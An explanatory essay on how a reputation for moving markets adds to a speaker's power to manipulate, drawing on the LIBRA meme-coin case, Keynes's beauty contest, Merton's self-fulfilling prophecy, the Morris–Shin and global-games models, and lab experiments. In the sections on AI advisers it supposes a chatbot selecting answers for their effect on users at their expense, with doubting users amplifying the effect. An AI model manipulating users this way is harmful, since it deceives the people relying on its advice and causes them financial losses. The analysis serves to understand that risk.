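# How an AI system's reputation for moving markets adds to its power to manipulate

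## What it means to be known for moving markets

A speaker has a reputation for market influence when many people believe that the speaker's statements move prices, whether or not the statements are accurate. Central bankers, rating agencies, famous investors and some heads of state have such a reputation. It gives them power even over listeners who doubt a statement, who may still act on it because other listeners probably will. Economists have discussed this mechanism since the 1930s. It is now relevant to AI advisers, meaning AI systems, usually chatbots, that many people consult before they invest, buy, vote or make other decisions. If people came to think that an AI adviser moves markets, that belief alone could give the adviser, or whoever controls it, more power over what people do.

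A 2025 case shows the mechanism without any AI. On 14 February 2025, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, posted on X about a new crypto token called LIBRA. He wrote "The world wants to invest in Argentina" and included the token's address, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The controversy surrounding Argentine President Javier Milei and the LIBRA token* (2025). LIBRA was a meme coin, a token that typically pays its holders nothing and whose price depends on attention. About an hour after the post, one token cost around $5 and all of them together were worth more than $4 billion. The German broadcaster DW reported that the price peaked at $5.20 and dropped to $0.99 within hours of Milei withdrawing his support. More than 44,000 investors lost money, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026).

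### Two reasons to follow a speaker

Dave Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports, was one of the people who lost money. He later said, "I was buying like every other fool." He had bought after the post, betting on Milei's credibility, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei stumbles into crypto memecoin scandal before US trip* (2025).

Another trader might read the same post, doubt that LIBRA will ever help an Argentine business, and expect the token to end at zero. But she knows how many people follow the president, expects thousands of them to buy within the hour, and plans to sell to them, so she places the same order as Portnoy. If the token costs $1 when she sees the post, and she thinks she can sell it for $3 if the crowd arrives but will lose everything if it doesn't, her expected profit per token is 3*q* − 1 dollars, where *q* is the probability she gives to the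 crowd arriving. She buys whenever *q* is above one third. The probability that Milei's claims are true affects her decision only if it changes her guess about what other people will do.

Portnoy followed the speaker out of trust, believing that the speaker was right. The imagined trader has a coordination motive, which is a reason to do what she expects others to do, whether or not they are right. The two motives look identical in the price chart, but they lead to different behaviour when somebody refutes the statement. A buyer who trusted the post sells once he reads a convincing rebuttal. The sceptical trader already agreed with the rebuttal before she bought, so she sells only if she thinks the other holders have read it too.

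Most real buyers probably have some of each motive, and a pure sceptic is hard to find. Buyers of the token that Donald Trump launched in January 2025 come fairly close. Its website presented it as a means of support and not as an investment, yet traders tried to make large profits on it, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the price peaked at nearly $75. Egor Sidelska, co-founder of the investment firm Magnet Capital, called it "a joke" in InvestorDaily's *Despite its success, is Trump's meme coin a joke*, and said its market value rose from $160 million to $3 billion in an hour. Because the sellers disclaimed any investment value, trust in a claim about value cannot explain much of the buying. Loyalty to Trump can explain some of it, though, so the case is only suggestive. By November 2026 the token traded below $1, as Conlin reported in *Trump hosts gala for meme coin investors as his token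 plunges to record lows* (2026).

Meme coins make the distinction easy to see because they have almost no fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth from its future payments, apart from what others will pay for it. Shares and bonds do have fundamental value, so a statement can move their prices for a good reason if the speaker knows something about those payments. But the same statement also tells each listener what everyone else has just heard. Economists call information a public signal if everyone receives it and knows that others receive it, and a private signal if only one person has it. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, describe an investor who has one signal of each kind, both equally accurate. She gives them equal weight when predicting what the asset will pay, but gives the public signal more weight when predicting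 what the average investor expects, because the others have seen it too.

Full publicity creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If Milei had sent his sentence privately to each of his followers, they would all have learned just as much about LIBRA, but none would have known that the others were reading it too. How much common knowledge the sceptic needs depends on who else is in the market. If there are trusting buyers, she only has to know that they are there. If everyone is a sceptic, each must expect the others to buy, and must expect them to expect the same of one another. A speaker's established reputation is one of the few things that could sustain those expectations.

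A statement can move a market without being manipulation, which here means choosing a statement for its effect on what people do, at their expense and regardless of its truth. Milei said that he had no detailed knowledge of LIBRA and no ties to the project. The US government turned down an Argentine request for cooperation, holding that a politician's promotion of a speculative asset does not amount to luring people into a trap, as Alconada Mon reported in *El gobierno de EE.UU. no ve que en el caso $LIBRA haya...* (2026). An Argentine judge dismissed the case against Milei and ten others on 23 October 2026, finding no crime, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Clears Milei and 10 in LIBRA Case* (2026). The dismissal was not yet final the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Milei Says LIBRA Controversy Was Used to Pressure Argentina's Government* (2026), and on 11 November a federal prosecutor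 opposed reopening the case, as Caldero reported in *Prosecutor Opposes Reopening Milei Coin Case* (2026). LIBRA is therefore a clear case of market influence in which no court has found wrongdoing, and a speaker with this kind of reputation can do a great deal of damage without meaning to.

### Hobbes, Keynes and Merton

The idea that being thought powerful makes someone powerful is much older than financial economics. Thomas Hobbes wrote in "Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness", the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that "Reputation of power, is Power". He reasoned that people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it, and their support then makes the appearance true. Power is therefore "like to Fame, increasing as it proceeds". He added that success brings a reputation for wisdom or good fortune, and that either one makes people fear a man or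 rely on him. Hobbes was writing about politics, but the remark also fits speakers whose statements move markets, because an investor who has watched a tip pay off often cannot tell whether the tipster was wise, was lucky, or caused the rise.

John Maynard Keynes applied this idea to finance in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average choice. A sensible competitor tries to work out what average opinion expects average opinion to be, rather than picking the faces that she or most people really find prettiest. Similarly, Keynes argued, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe that the market will value it at 20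 in three months. The LIBRA sceptic applies the same reasoning in reverse, paying for something she thinks worthless because she expects the market to pay more for it soon.

Keynes called forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation" and forecasting an asset's yield over its whole life "enterprise". He claimed only that the risk of speculation winning out over enterprise grows as markets become better organised. He also wrote that the game "does not even require gulls amongst the public", because professionals can play it among themselves, as children play Old Maid, all knowing that the bad card is going round. He seems right that the players can all know this, but he passes a little too quickly over where their profits come from. In a token that pays nothing, every dollar one trader takes out is a dollar that another put in, so the players as a group cannot make a profit. If none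 of them believes in the token, at least some must be wrong about how fast they can sell.

Keynes's contest has no speaker, but suppose that a well-known judge announces, before the entries close, that photograph 37 is the prettiest. Competitors who admire the judge's taste will pick 37. So will many who think the judge has no taste, if they expect the announcement to sway the rest.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), is the better guide to what happens to the speaker's standing afterwards. In Merton's parable, a rumour spreads in 1932 that the Last National Bank, a sound institution, is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour to queue for their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that sets off behaviour that makes the account true. His most important point for reputations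 is that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) narrows the definition, which helps separate the two kinds of follower. It requires that at least some of the people involved misread the cause. In a bank run, depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound, when it failed because they withdrew their money. If everyone understands the cause, as with driving on the left in Britain, the behaviour is a convention. By this test, the trusting buyers of a coin are part of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because they take the rising price as evidence that the speaker was right. The sceptics follow something closer to a convention, though both groups can be buying during the same price rise.

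Biggs also distinguished bank runs from bubbles. A run ends by confirming the rumour, whereas in a bubble the belief in high returns fulfils itself for a while before the crash refutes it. Applied to LIBRA, this means that the crash discredited the claim that the token was a good investment, but not the claim that a post by Milei could move a price, which the spike had already demonstrated to everyone at once.

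### From a statement to a reputation

When a speaker known for moving markets makes a statement, people predict how others will react and buy or sell accordingly. The price moves, and the speaker or someone close to the speaker gains. People then revise their opinion of the speaker, so the speaker's reputation grows or fades before the next statement.

Any of these links can break. If few people hear the statement, or each hears it alone, they have little basis for expecting others to trade on it. If the market is large, the orders may hardly affect the price; an hour-old token is far easier to move than a government bond. A price move after a statement also doesn't prove that the statement caused it, a problem that studies of Elon Musk's posts, among others, have to address.

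The person whose name draws buyers may not be the one who profits, and the two may not even know each other. After the LIBRA crash, Hayden Davis, an entrepreneur who had helped to launch the token, acknowledged holding some of the profits and said he would put them back into it. The crash mostly hurt Milei, and Argentina's main share index fell by as much as 5.8 percent during the next trading day, the Buenos Aires Times reported. When a coin linked to Hunter Biden, a son of the former US president, collapsed in September 2026, about 80 percent of its buyers lost money and one unidentified trader made nearly $1 million, as Mion reported in *Hunter Biden lashes out after $LAPTOP meme coin collapse* (2026).

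The reputation may or may not then grow. A speaker has a reputation for accuracy as well as one for influence, and the same episode can lower one and raise the other. After LIBRA, a trader could reasonably trust Milei's tips less but expect them to have more effect on the market, which raises the sceptic's *q* for the next post. But the people who lost money may stay away next time, and the sceptic has to allow for that. If enough of them stay away, Milei's reputation for influence falls along with his reputation for accuracy.

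### Why AI advisers raise the question now

Many people now ask a handful of AI systems similar questions, including questions about money, often just before they act. Surveys and trading studies have begun to measure how many investors do so. A popular chatbot thus has a very large audience ready to act, which used to require a presidency or a central bank. But it answers each user in a separate conversation instead of making a public statement, so users do not see what others were told. They can still have a motive to coordinate, but only if they believe that many other people are asking the same system and getting much the same answer.

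A reputation for moving markets could add to an AI system's power to manipulate by extending its influence to people who doubt its answers. Without that reputation, an adviser that gave manipulative answers could move only those who trusted it, and a warning that chatbots make mistakes would shrink that group. If people come to believe that the adviser moves markets, doubters also have a reason to buy what it recommends, because they expect the price to rise. Their buying raises the price, which looks to trusting users like proof that the adviser was right. The warning loses much of its force because the doubters never relied on the answers being correct. The definition of manipulation does not require the system to have feelings or a grudge. The developer may train or instruct the system to favour certain answers, or the system may itself select answers for their effect on users as a result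 of its training.

Market reactions to an AI adviser's statements are different from reactions to statements by the company that makes it. If an AI developer announces an accounting product and the shares of accounting-software firms fall, investors have responded to news about competition, much as they would to news from any other firm. If the developer's chatbot advises its users to sell those shares and the shares fall, investors have responded to the adviser. Evidence that AI companies move markets is therefore not evidence that AI advisers do. However, when a company advertises its chatbot's skill at picking shares, the company's own statements build the adviser's reputation.

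## Why a public statement gets more weight than its accuracy deserves

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, used a game modelled on Keynes's newspaper competition to calculate how much extra weight people give a public signal when they want to match one another as well as be right. That extra weight measures how much influence a speaker gains from having everyone listen at once.

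### The model, step by step

A large crowd of people each choose a number, which we can think of as the price an investor is willing to pay. There is a true value, θ (theta), which nobody sees. Each person loses points for being far from θ and for being far from the other people's numbers, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. The coordination motive has weight *r*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the wish to be close to the truth has weight 1 − *r*. The best choice is then an average of two guesses:

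action = (1 − *r*) × (her guess of θ) + *r* × (her guess of the average action)

She sees a public signal *y*, which is θ plus an error, and a private signal *x*, which is θ plus a separate error of her own. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal has small errors. Morris and Shin call the public signal's precision α and the private signal's precision β.

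Her guess of θ is simple. She weights each signal by its precision, which gives (α*y* + β*x*)/(α + β).

To guess the average action, she has to consider how other people use their signals. Suppose that each of them puts weight *k* on the private signal and 1 − *k* on the public one. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, so the average action is *k*θ + (1 − *k*)*y*. She knows *y* already and has a guess of θ. Putting both into the first equation gives:

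action = (1 − *r* + *rk*) × (her guess of θ) + *r*(1 − *k*) × *y*

The public signal now counts twice. It is part of her guess of θ, because it is evidence about the truth, and it also appears as a separate term, because other people use it. A reputation for market influence enters through that separate term. If she thought everyone else ignored the speaker, *k* would be 1, the term would be zero, and she would give the statement only the weight its accuracy deserves.

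Everyone else is reasoning in the same way, so in equilibrium the weight she puts on her own private signal must also be *k*. That means *k* = (1 − *r* + *rk*)β/(α + β), and solving for *k* gives β(1 − *r*)/(α + β(1 − *r*)). The rest goes to the public signal:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

The coordination motive thus makes people act as if their private information were less precise than it is, with its precision multiplied by 1 − *r*. Morris and Shin also prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

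If the two signals are equally precise (α = β = 1), the weight on the public signal is 0.50 when *r* is 0, 0.67 when *r* is 0.5, and 0.91 when *r* is 0.9. If the speaker secretly adds 10 to the public signal, the average action rises by 5, 6.7 or 9.1, respectively. The lie and the listeners' opinion of the speaker's accuracy are the same in each case, but at *r* = 0.9 the lie moves listeners almost twice as far as it would if they cared only about the truth (*r* = 0).

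The effect is proportionally larger for a speaker whom people doubt. If the public signal is only a tenth as precise as a private one (α = 0.1), it deserves a weight of 0.09. At *r* = 0.9 it gets 0.50, more than five times as much. But if α is zero, the weight is zero for any *r* below 1, so a speaker whose statements everyone knows to be uninformative has no influence in this model. Explaining the LIBRA sceptic, who bought a token she thought worthless, therefore requires a different model. Morris and Shin mention an older literature on "sunspots", signals that carry no information about the fundamentals but still coordinate behaviour. Games of all-or-nothing coordination also allow for purchases like hers.

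The public signal gains weight at each step in the chain of guesses about other people's guesses. If the public and private signals are equally precise, a person gives her private signal a weight of one half when she guesses θ, a quarter when she guesses the average person's guess of θ, and an eighth one step further along. The public signal gets the rest. A larger *r* makes the later steps matter more.

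Morris and Shin assume that everyone cares equally about everyone else. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) instead lets each person care more about some people than others. People with strong coordination motives respond more to the public signal, and so do people whose contacts have strong ones. A trader surrounded by other short-term traders would therefore react more to a market-moving speaker than her own motives alone would suggest.

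### When more public information does harm

In the model, a gain from second-guessing other people is always somebody else's loss. Morris and Shin therefore judge the outcome for society only by how far actions are from the truth, on average, after squaring the distances. The expected loss is:

(α + β(1 − *r*)²) / (α + β(1 − *r*))²

In the earlier example of the doubted speaker, with α = 0.1, β = 1 and *r* = 0.9, the loss is 2.75 with the public signal. Without it, everyone would rely on private information and the loss would be 1. People would be much closer to the truth if the speaker had kept quiet, yet no one can do better by ignoring the statement while everyone else uses it. Morris and Shin concluded that public information can be "too effective" at influencing actions. They cited Australia, which moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that errors in the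 monthly ones were making markets too volatile.

They also pointed out a longer-term problem, which is that people have less reason to pay for private information if it counts for less in their decisions. This could reinforce itself, because in the formula a fall in β, the precision of private information, further raises the weight on the public signal. At *r* = 0.5, halving β raises that weight from 0.67 to 0.80.

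Many readers took the paper as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson's (2006) comment on it, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours openness. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). This expression is negative when *r* is below one half and peaks at one eighth, when *r* = 3/4. So for added precision to do harm, the variance of the public error must be more than eight times that of the private error, and more than 10⅔ times if *r* is 5/8 or 7/8. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts had been more accurate than private ones.

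The algebra is right, but a factor of eight sounds more extreme than it is because it compares variances. In terms of typical error, the condition requires the speaker's to be about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as large as a listener's. That would be strange for a central bank but ordinary for a celebrity recommending a share. The condition also concerns only small improvements to an existing signal. Svensson's threshold for a public signal being worse than silence is much less demanding, and is met whenever α is below β(2*r* − 1). At *r* = 0.9, that covers any public signal less than 80 percent as precise as a private one.

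In *Social Value of Public Information*, their reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted his conclusions but noted that this threshold gets high as *r* approaches 1. They also questioned the assumption that the errors are independent. If the same flawed conventional wisdom has affected both everyone's private information and the central bank's announcement, that announcement can leave people worse off than a less accurate one based on separate evidence. Svensson answered that publishing the bank's best estimate still helps in what he considered the sensible version of their example. Neither side claimed to have settled the general case.

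Svensson's defence rests on facts about central banks, so it does not automatically cover other speakers. An AI adviser may well be better informed than most of its users on many questions, in which case listening to it would benefit them on average as long as it is honest. But people also give more weight to a more precise signal, so a good record makes any later falsehood more powerful. With α = 4, β = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of 0.89, and secretly adding 10 to it moves the average action by 8.9.

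Both sides of the welfare dispute assume an honest signal whose errors are accidental and average out to zero. In my example of the 10 extra units, I also assume that nobody suspects the speaker.

*Creating Confusion*, by contrast, finds that when rational listeners know a politician has a motive to mislead them, they allow for the slant. Their beliefs are then right on average but noisier than they would otherwise be. But suspicion is not a complete defence. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond 2007) models a regime that people can overthrow only by acting together. It finds that propaganda can improve the regime's chances of survival even when everyone is perfectly rational, provided the signals people receive are precise enough.

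### What people do in the laboratory

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested the model on 288 participants, mostly students, in Strasbourg. In each round, the computer paired people at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Both partners saw one shared hint, and each saw a private one. Every hint was within 10 of the hidden number, so the shared and private hints were equally precise. Each participant then chose a number and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number and to their partner's choice. Cornand and Heinemann varied *r* by changing the payoffs.

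The researchers later added sessions at *r* = 0.75. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, give the average weights from the later rounds, which translate into these weights on the public signal:

| *r* | Deserved by accuracy | Predicted with two levels of reasoning | Predicted in equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
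| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | approaches 1 | 0.76 |

People give the public signal extra weight, and more of it as *r* rises, but much less than the equilibrium predicts. The extra weight is about a third of the predicted amount at *r* = 0.5 and about half at *r* = 0.75. A falsehood of 10 units in the public signal would therefore move the average choice by 5.6 units at *r* = 0.5, instead of the predicted 6.7, and by 6.6 units at *r* = 0.75, instead of 8. In the 2010 paper, 38 percent of participants wrote, without being asked about it, that the public signal was more informative about their partner's decision. Participants also varied widely. At *r* = 0.75, about 22 percent weighted the public and private signals equally, while 12.5 percent ignored their private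 signal.

Cornand and Heinemann's explanation is that people follow the chain of guesses for only a step or two. A person at level 1 makes her best estimate of the hidden number and forgets that her partner has also seen the common hint. At level 2 she assumes that her partner is at level 1, and gives the common hint more weight because it helps to predict the partner's choice. At level 3 she assumes that her partner is at level 2. With *r* = 0.5, the weights on the common hint at these three levels are 0.50, 0.63 and 0.66, and at higher levels they approach 0.67. The observed weight is close to the level 2 weight at *r* = 0.75, but lies between the weights for levels 1 and 2 at *r* = 0.25 and 0.5, so the explanation fits only roughly.

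Shallow reasoning would protect people most from the speakers they doubt. For the speaker with α = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9, level-2 listeners would give the public signal a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.50, and the loss would be 0.97, slightly lower than with no public signal. Cornand and Heinemann show that in the Morris–Shin model, a more precise public signal always helps if nobody reasons beyond level 2. But even a small share of people who reason all the way to equilibrium can make it harmful again if everyone else reasons at least at level 1. Professional traders, who are paid to guess what other traders will do, may well reason further than students.

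A second experiment gives more cause for concern, because participants gave an inaccurate public hint more weight than theory predicted. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, had 108 participants in Lyon play in groups of six and varied the accuracy of the public hint. Private hints were always within 10 of the hidden number, while public ones were within 5, 10 or 20. Participants first gave their best estimate of the number, then made a choice that was rewarded for closeness to both the number and the group. With *r* = 0.85 and equally accurate hints, they gave the public one a weight of 0.75, against a prediction of 0.87, much as in Strasbourg. With the least accurate public hint, they gave it 0.61, against a prediction of 0.41.

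Most of that excess was present before coordination played any part. In the plain estimate, participants gave the poor hint a weight of 0.36 when its accuracy justified about 0.10, and gave the good hint 0.72 when its accuracy justified 0.90. The design may explain part of this, because participants had to choose a point between their two hints, and careless clicking would pull every average towards the middle. Baeriswyl and Cornand note, however, that participants often chose the extremes. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people give unreliable public speakers too much weight even before the coordination motive adds more.

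How many levels deep people reason about one another remains uncertain. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) removed the limits on which numbers players could choose and gave them related signals, and choices moved closer to equilibrium. In *Do You Know That I Know That You Know...?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2021) surveyed firms about their own expectations and their beliefs about others' expectations, and found little evidence that limited levels of reasoning help reconcile theory with the data. The evidence that behaviour in Strasbourg departed from theory is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

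Players may also care more about a message's clarity than its accuracy. In *Clarity trumps content*, Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) let players buy signals from sources that differed in how informative they were and how uniformly people would interpret them. When the incentive to coordinate was strong, players chose a clear source over a more informative but unclear one at the same price. A speaker who wants to move a crowd may therefore gain more from a blunt recommendation that everyone interprets the same way than from a careful, better-informed one.

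## How one visible first mover can tip everyone else

In the Morris–Shin game, a person who gets a little closer to the average choice does a little better. The LIBRA sceptic's purchase, by contrast, paid off only if enough other people bought too. Economists have closely studied bank runs and currency attacks, which work in a similar way. They are also simpler, because everyone who joins a successful currency attack can make money.

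### Why a little uncertainty leaves only one outcome

Suppose a central bank has promised to hold its currency at a fixed exchange rate, called a peg. Traders can attack the peg by borrowing the currency and selling it for dollars. If enough of them do, the bank abandons the peg, the currency falls, and the traders can repay their loans with fewer dollars. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) uses θ for the strength of the peg, meaning the share of all the traders' money that must be used in the attack before the peg breaks. Attacking costs *t*, mostly in interest. A trader who attacks gains 1 − *t* if the peg breaks and loses *t* if it holds, and one who stays out gets nothing either way.

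A peg with θ at or below 0 falls by itself, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone attacks. In between, if θ is common knowledge, traders may all attack because they expect the others to attack, or all stay out because they expect the others to stay out. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, call a currency in this middle range "ripe for attack". They note that, by most accounts, Europe's exchange rate system was ripe for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. A theory that allows both outcomes cannot explain why the attacks came when they did.

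In a global game, each player sees the state of the world with a slight private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme first studied such games in 1993 and found that even a tiny error can leave only one outcome. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2002), in *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises*, explain why such a small error matters. A trader might read the strength of a currency peg as 0.50 and know that nobody's reading is off by more than 0.01, so the true strength must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. But another trader may have read 0.52 and must allow that someone else read 0.54, who in turn would have to allow for 0.56, and so on. Everyone knows the peg's strength almost exactly, but it is not common knowledge that the strength is anywhere near 0.50.

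These doubts let traders reason from the clear cases to the uncertain ones. A trader with a low enough reading attacks regardless of what the others do, because the peg will probably fall by itself. A trader with a slightly higher reading expects those attacks, so attacking is profitable for her too, and the same reasoning applies to the next reading up. Similar reasoning works downwards from pegs that nobody can break. Traders with very high readings don't attack, which discourages those with slightly lower readings. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and traders attack only if their readings are below it.

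Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, derive the cutoff simply. A trader whose reading is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how it ranks among the others, so she treats every share of attackers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A peg of strength θ then breaks with probability 1 − θ. She is indifferent between attacking and holding back when this probability equals the cost of attacking, *t*, so the critical strength is 1 − *t*. If *t* is 0.4, only pegs weaker than 0.6 fall.

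Pegs between 0.60 and 1 survive only because traders are afraid to attack unless enough others join them. They would all profit if they attacked together, so they have a lot to gain from a leader who can get them to attack at the same moment.

### A leader whom everyone can see

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues add one large trader to a crowd of small ones. Suppose he controls a tenth of the money, is much better informed than the others, and acts at the same time as they do, so nobody sees his move. At a strength of 0.60, the small traders still commit 60 percent of their money, which is now 0.54 of the total. The large trader can tell that the peg is breakable and adds his whole 0.10. Together they commit 0.64, which is more than the 0.60 they need, so the critical strength rises to 0.64. If he controls half the money, it rises to 0.80.

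Now suppose that traders can choose when to act and can see what others have done. Small traders wait, because no one of them can influence the rest and each may learn something from the large trader. He has nothing to learn from people who are waiting, so he moves first. This table gives the critical strength in each case for *t* = 0.4, assuming that the small traders' errors are tiny and that the large trader is either far better or far worse informed than they are:

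| Large trader | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poorly informed, unseen | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Well informed, unseen | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Poorly informed, seen | 0.64 if he attacks, 0.54 if not | 0.80 if he attacks, 0.30 if not |
| Well informed, seen | 1 if he attacks, 0 if not | 1 if he attacks, 0 if not |

When everyone can see what a well-informed leader does, the small traders ignore their own readings of the peg. If he attacks, they infer that he found the peg breakable, and their own readings are too crude by comparison to change their minds. Each trader also knows that the others saw the attack and drew the same conclusion. They all join in, so any peg with a strength below 1 falls. The leader expects this, so he is willing to attack any such peg. If he stays out, the traders infer that an attack would fail, and nobody attacks even a very weak peg.

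Corsetti and colleagues conclude that the leader's "absolute size is irrelevant" when others can see him move first and he knows far more than they do. His move brings in everyone else's money, so it makes no difference whether he starts with a tenth of the total or half. If he knows only somewhat more than his followers, his size matters again. Even when the gap in information is large, size matters indirectly, because it attracts the attention he needs. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini report anecdotal evidence that banks in the 1990s offered hedge funds credit and trading services partly to follow what the funds were doing.

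A poorly informed leader has much less influence, even when the others can see what he does. They learn from his attack that his money is already committed, but they learn nothing about the peg. If he has a tenth of the money, he moves the critical strength between 0.54 and 0.64, a range as wide as his share.

When a trader with a tenth of the money attacks, the critical strength is 0.64 if he is well informed but unseen, and also if he is seen but poorly informed. It rises to 1 if he is both seen and well informed, so his influence over the crowd comes mainly from combining visibility with good information.

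In the model, the small traders correctly judge how well informed the leader is. But their choices depend only on what they believe, so a leader with an undeserved reputation for knowledge would attract the same following until people found him out, which might take a long time. If everyone follows him, any peg below 1 breaks whether or not he knew anything about it, and the result looks like proof of his judgement, as it did for Merton's prophet.

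A speaker known only for moving markets, with no money and no special knowledge, would have no effect in this model. That seems wrong for LIBRA, probably because the model's single outcome depends on people having good private information. Morris and Shin show in *Global Games* that several outcomes become possible again if public information is accurate enough relative to private information. Take an investment that pays 1 more if everyone joins than if nobody does, and a public signal about it with a typical error of 0.2. Their condition gives a single outcome if private signals have a typical error of 0.1, but allows several if that error is also about 0.2. Almost everyone knows that a meme coin will pay nothing, and few people have private information about its value. A reputation for moving the price could then decide which outcome people expect, so the sceptic's purchase could make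 sense.

However, a signal unrelated to the payoffs does not automatically coordinate people. In *Sunspots in Global Games*, Heinemann and Moradi (2018) ran a speculative-attack experiment in which participants could pay to read an irrelevant announcement. Most groups ended up playing as if it did not exist.

### Evidence from experiments and real attacks

Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence that visibility matters than that information does. Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005) tested the model of Corsetti and colleagues and found support for its prediction that a large speculator makes the others more aggressive. In *Speculative Attacks*, Cheung and Friedman (2008) let participants join or leave an attack at any moment while the currency peg could weaken. Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 cases where they were possible. They succeeded more often when participants could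 see how much money was already committed to the attack, and more often still when one speculator was larger than the rest. Making that speculator even larger or better informed did not significantly increase the effect.

The absence of an information effect is some evidence against the theory, although Cheung and Friedman did not design their game to match any one model. In their game, participants who could see the attack growing already knew much of what they would have learned from a leader's move. Participants who had experience with large speculators also responded more strongly to the public information, so part of a leader's influence may come from what followers have learned.

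Evidence from real currencies is mixed on whether other investors follow a well-known trader. Many people believe that the financier George Soros was essential to the successful attack on the British pound in 1992. But an International Monetary Fund study of the Asian crisis up to late 1997 found that hedge funds were among the last investors to join the herd, as Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues report. Between 1997 and 1999, some hedge funds apparently lost heavily because most other investors traded against them, according to Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini.

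The model also assumes that the large trader wants the peg to break. A pension fund with large investments in the country would prefer the peg to hold, and Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues note that such a fund's presence could make attacks less likely.

### When costless words are enough

If the leader in the model attacks and the peg holds, he loses *t* on every unit he committed. He therefore attacks only when he expects to win, so the others can learn from his move. Someone who only announces that the peg will fall loses nothing by being wrong. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

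Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed speaker can convey when his interests differ from his listener's. Suppose that a share's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker knows the value and wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 too high, while she wants to be right. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between what she believes and the figure he or she wants her to believe. If she believed exact figures, he would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, he would add 0.2, so exact figures are useless to her.

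Vague statements can still be honest. Suppose a speaker knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's estimate of it to be 0.1 too high. He says "low" when the value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The listener then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At a true value of 0.3 he wants her to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 he prefers "low" and above it "high", so he tells the truth. But the more their interests differ, the less he can convey, and once he wants her estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, she can learn nothing from him.

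When a market-moving speaker talks about what people should do together, listeners can apply a further test to his messages. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once people believed it, and self-signalling if he wants people to believe it only when it is true. "I am about to attack this currency" is self-committing, because attacking is profitable if others believe him and join in. It is not self-signalling if he has already bet against the currency, since he would then want others to attack even if he planned to do nothing more. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that listeners should disbelieve messages that are self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but suspected that such talk would still help people coordinate a good deal.

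*Global Games* describes a similar limit for two investors who can talk before deciding whether to invest. They can report their private information truthfully and reach the best joint result if neither gains from the other's investment while staying out himself. Fully truthful reporting breaks down if each gains from the other's investment whatever he does himself. Anyone who recommends a token he already owns is in this second situation, because each new buyer helps raise its price. Large currency traders are often in it too. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini point out that such a trader prefers secrecy while he is building a position, because imitators would move the price against him, and gains from publicity only afterwards. Traders call promoting a position they already hold "talking one's book". Listeners who can verify the trader's position know that he has risked money, but they also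 know that he gains if they follow him.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared leading by words with leading by action in the laboratory. Participants played three simple games in which they received a message from their opponent, saw what the opponent had done in the previous round, or learned nothing. Both messages and observed actions improved cooperation and coordination, and which worked better depended on the game. A speaker can therefore coordinate people without staking money, at least when the speaker has little reason to mislead them.

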